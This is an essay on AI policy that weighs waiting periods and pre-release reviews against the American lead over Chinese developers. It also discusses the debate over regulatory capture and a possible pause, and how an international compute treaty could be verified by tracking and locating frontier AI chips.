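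Rules that make developers wait could easily set them back by longer than the wait itself. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build its successors. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The extra delay presumably arises because slower research on one model holds up the ones after it. It is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

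The table compares these delays with the lead of the best closed models, most of them American, over the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese. In early 2026, Epoch AI put that lead at four months. Tests with private questions gave eight to ten months, so the last column uses nine.

| Measure | Delay | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2 per cent to training costs | 4.5 days | 4% | 2% |
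| A two-week review before each release | 14 days | 11% | 5% |
| A 14-day wait before using a model for AI research | 37 days | 30% | 14% |
| A 60-day wait before using a model for AI research | 126 days | 103% | 46% |

The shares are calculated on the assumption that Chinese developers do not slow down. That may be too pessimistic, because some of them could be learning from the outputs of American models, in which case delaying those models would slow those developers too. American companies also have unreleased models, so their true lead is probably longer than the public one. The last two delays are to a future milestone, and the lead may have changed by then.

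*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project itself, gives similar figures. It estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Because these figures and the earlier ones come from the same group's modelling, their agreement adds little confidence.

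Unlike the delays from Amodei's wait, the delays from a two-week review before release don't add up if the developer keeps working on its next model during the review. Each release comes two weeks late, so the lead in released models shrinks by two weeks in total, however many models the regulator reviews.

### The largest developers are also the ones in the race

Within one country, starting with the largest developers makes sense because they can afford the cost of complying. When countries compete, however, those are also the companies the government most wants to stay ahead. If the duties delay OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by two months each, the American lead shrinks by two months. The same delay at a mid-sized American developer six months behind them doesn't change that lead.

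A mid-sized developer is in more danger of losing customers to foreign companies than the leading developers are. It may be selling a model no better than the best Chinese ones, which people can download for free, and it has less revenue to pay for an audit. The leaders have better products and more money, so compliance costs hurt their ability to compete with foreign companies less than they hurt that of any developer behind them.

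The order of the duties therefore matters more than it did for pensions. Frameworks, incident reports and audits mostly cost money, and a government can impose them on the largest developers early without much risk to their lead. Waiting periods and government approval cause delays, and applying them to those same few companies does most of the damage to the national lead. But these companies' models also most need checking, so exempting them would defeat the purpose.

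The largest developers have accepted some delay voluntarily. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. OpenAI disclosed on the same day that it had paused training its most capable models in September, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Neither company seems to think it would lose the race by waiting a few weeks. But a company can drop a voluntary pause, unlike a legal duty, when a rival gets close.

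### The argument about falling behind China

The Trump administration's case against AI rules rests largely on the race with China. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 proposed limiting federal AI funding to states with burdensome AI laws, and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge such laws in court, as CSIS recounts. Leavy (2026) sides with the president in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Trump has since softened a little, saying in November 2026 "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

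If a small lead in AI brings decisive military or economic power, this position is reasonable, and even a month matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the larger claim is asserted more than shown. It is unclear which capabilities the lead must be in, or how a slightly better model leads to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, the country that built it may not be able to control it.

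David Sacks, the Trump adviser, objects to Amodei's November plan for a different reason. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. The suspicion is fair, because Anthropic would benefit if rules kept out smaller rivals. A staged start partly addresses it, because the largest developers would have to comply a year or two before anyone else. But it makes the China problem slightly worse, because Anthropic and its closest American rivals would have to comply first, while their Chinese rivals would not.

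Amodei accepts much of the argument about China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that developers could gain that time without giving up the American lead.

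Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the US government to talk to China about safety but keep its controls on chip exports, and he welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer to the worry about China is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. To protect that lead, Amodei supports three bills on chips. Parekh notes that Amodei also intends his principles for laws outside the United States.

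A slowdown of one or two years is longer than any estimate of the American lead, so the United States could manage it only if export controls slowed China down as well. Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would not amount to a year's slowdown. According to a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, China's best chips are falling further behind American ones, which matters because bigger training runs still tend to produce better models. However, Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with perhaps an eleventh of the compute, so a shortage of chips may not hold Chinese developers back for as long as Amodei hopes.

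On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request is more modest than a call for a pause, and it avoids the objection that one country would slow down alone. But governments would still have to agree to use the tools.

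*America First*, a newsletter article prompted by the letter, asks whether the United States needs an agreement. The case for coordination assumes that China would otherwise overtake the United States, but the article maintains that only one country can produce a frontier model. If so, the United States could slow down alone until China caught up, which current estimates suggest would take months rather than years.

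American law may change soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders support a bill on AI risks, although the White House may resist it.

### Shared limits, and how to check them

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research, but go as slowly as it could without losing. He prefers limiting the compute used for AI research to Amodei's method, in which an agency would block models that reach a given capability without adequate safeguards.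 Compute limits would also suit a treaty better, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether another country's safeguards are adequate.

A treaty needs some way to draw in reluctant governments. Under the margin rules, banks that had started complying could demand margin from large foreign banks that had not. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes using chips similarly. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier developers, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. A handful of companies make these chips and the machines needed to produce them, so the threat to withhold them is credible.

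The United States already restricts China's access to such chips. To persuade China to join, the United States would have to offer it chips, but Amodei and others rely on withholding them to preserve the lead. If China joined and then broke the agreement, it would keep the chips it had bought.

Checking that everyone complied would also get harder over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and divides verification into three tasks: stopping misuse of the chips in monitored data centres, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. The first two look technically feasible even as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first, because a small data centre looks much like any other building.

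Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100 chips. If each chip ran at 40 per cent of its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hidden site of that size could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is well below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in American and Korean law. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year, which the hidden site could perform in just over three months.

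Inspectors could use sales records, building permits and whistleblowers' reports as well as satellite images. Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent to a particular site. It looked only at large facilities and used public sources, so governments could do better. Counting chips would work best if it began soon, while a dangerous model still needs a data centre too large to hide.
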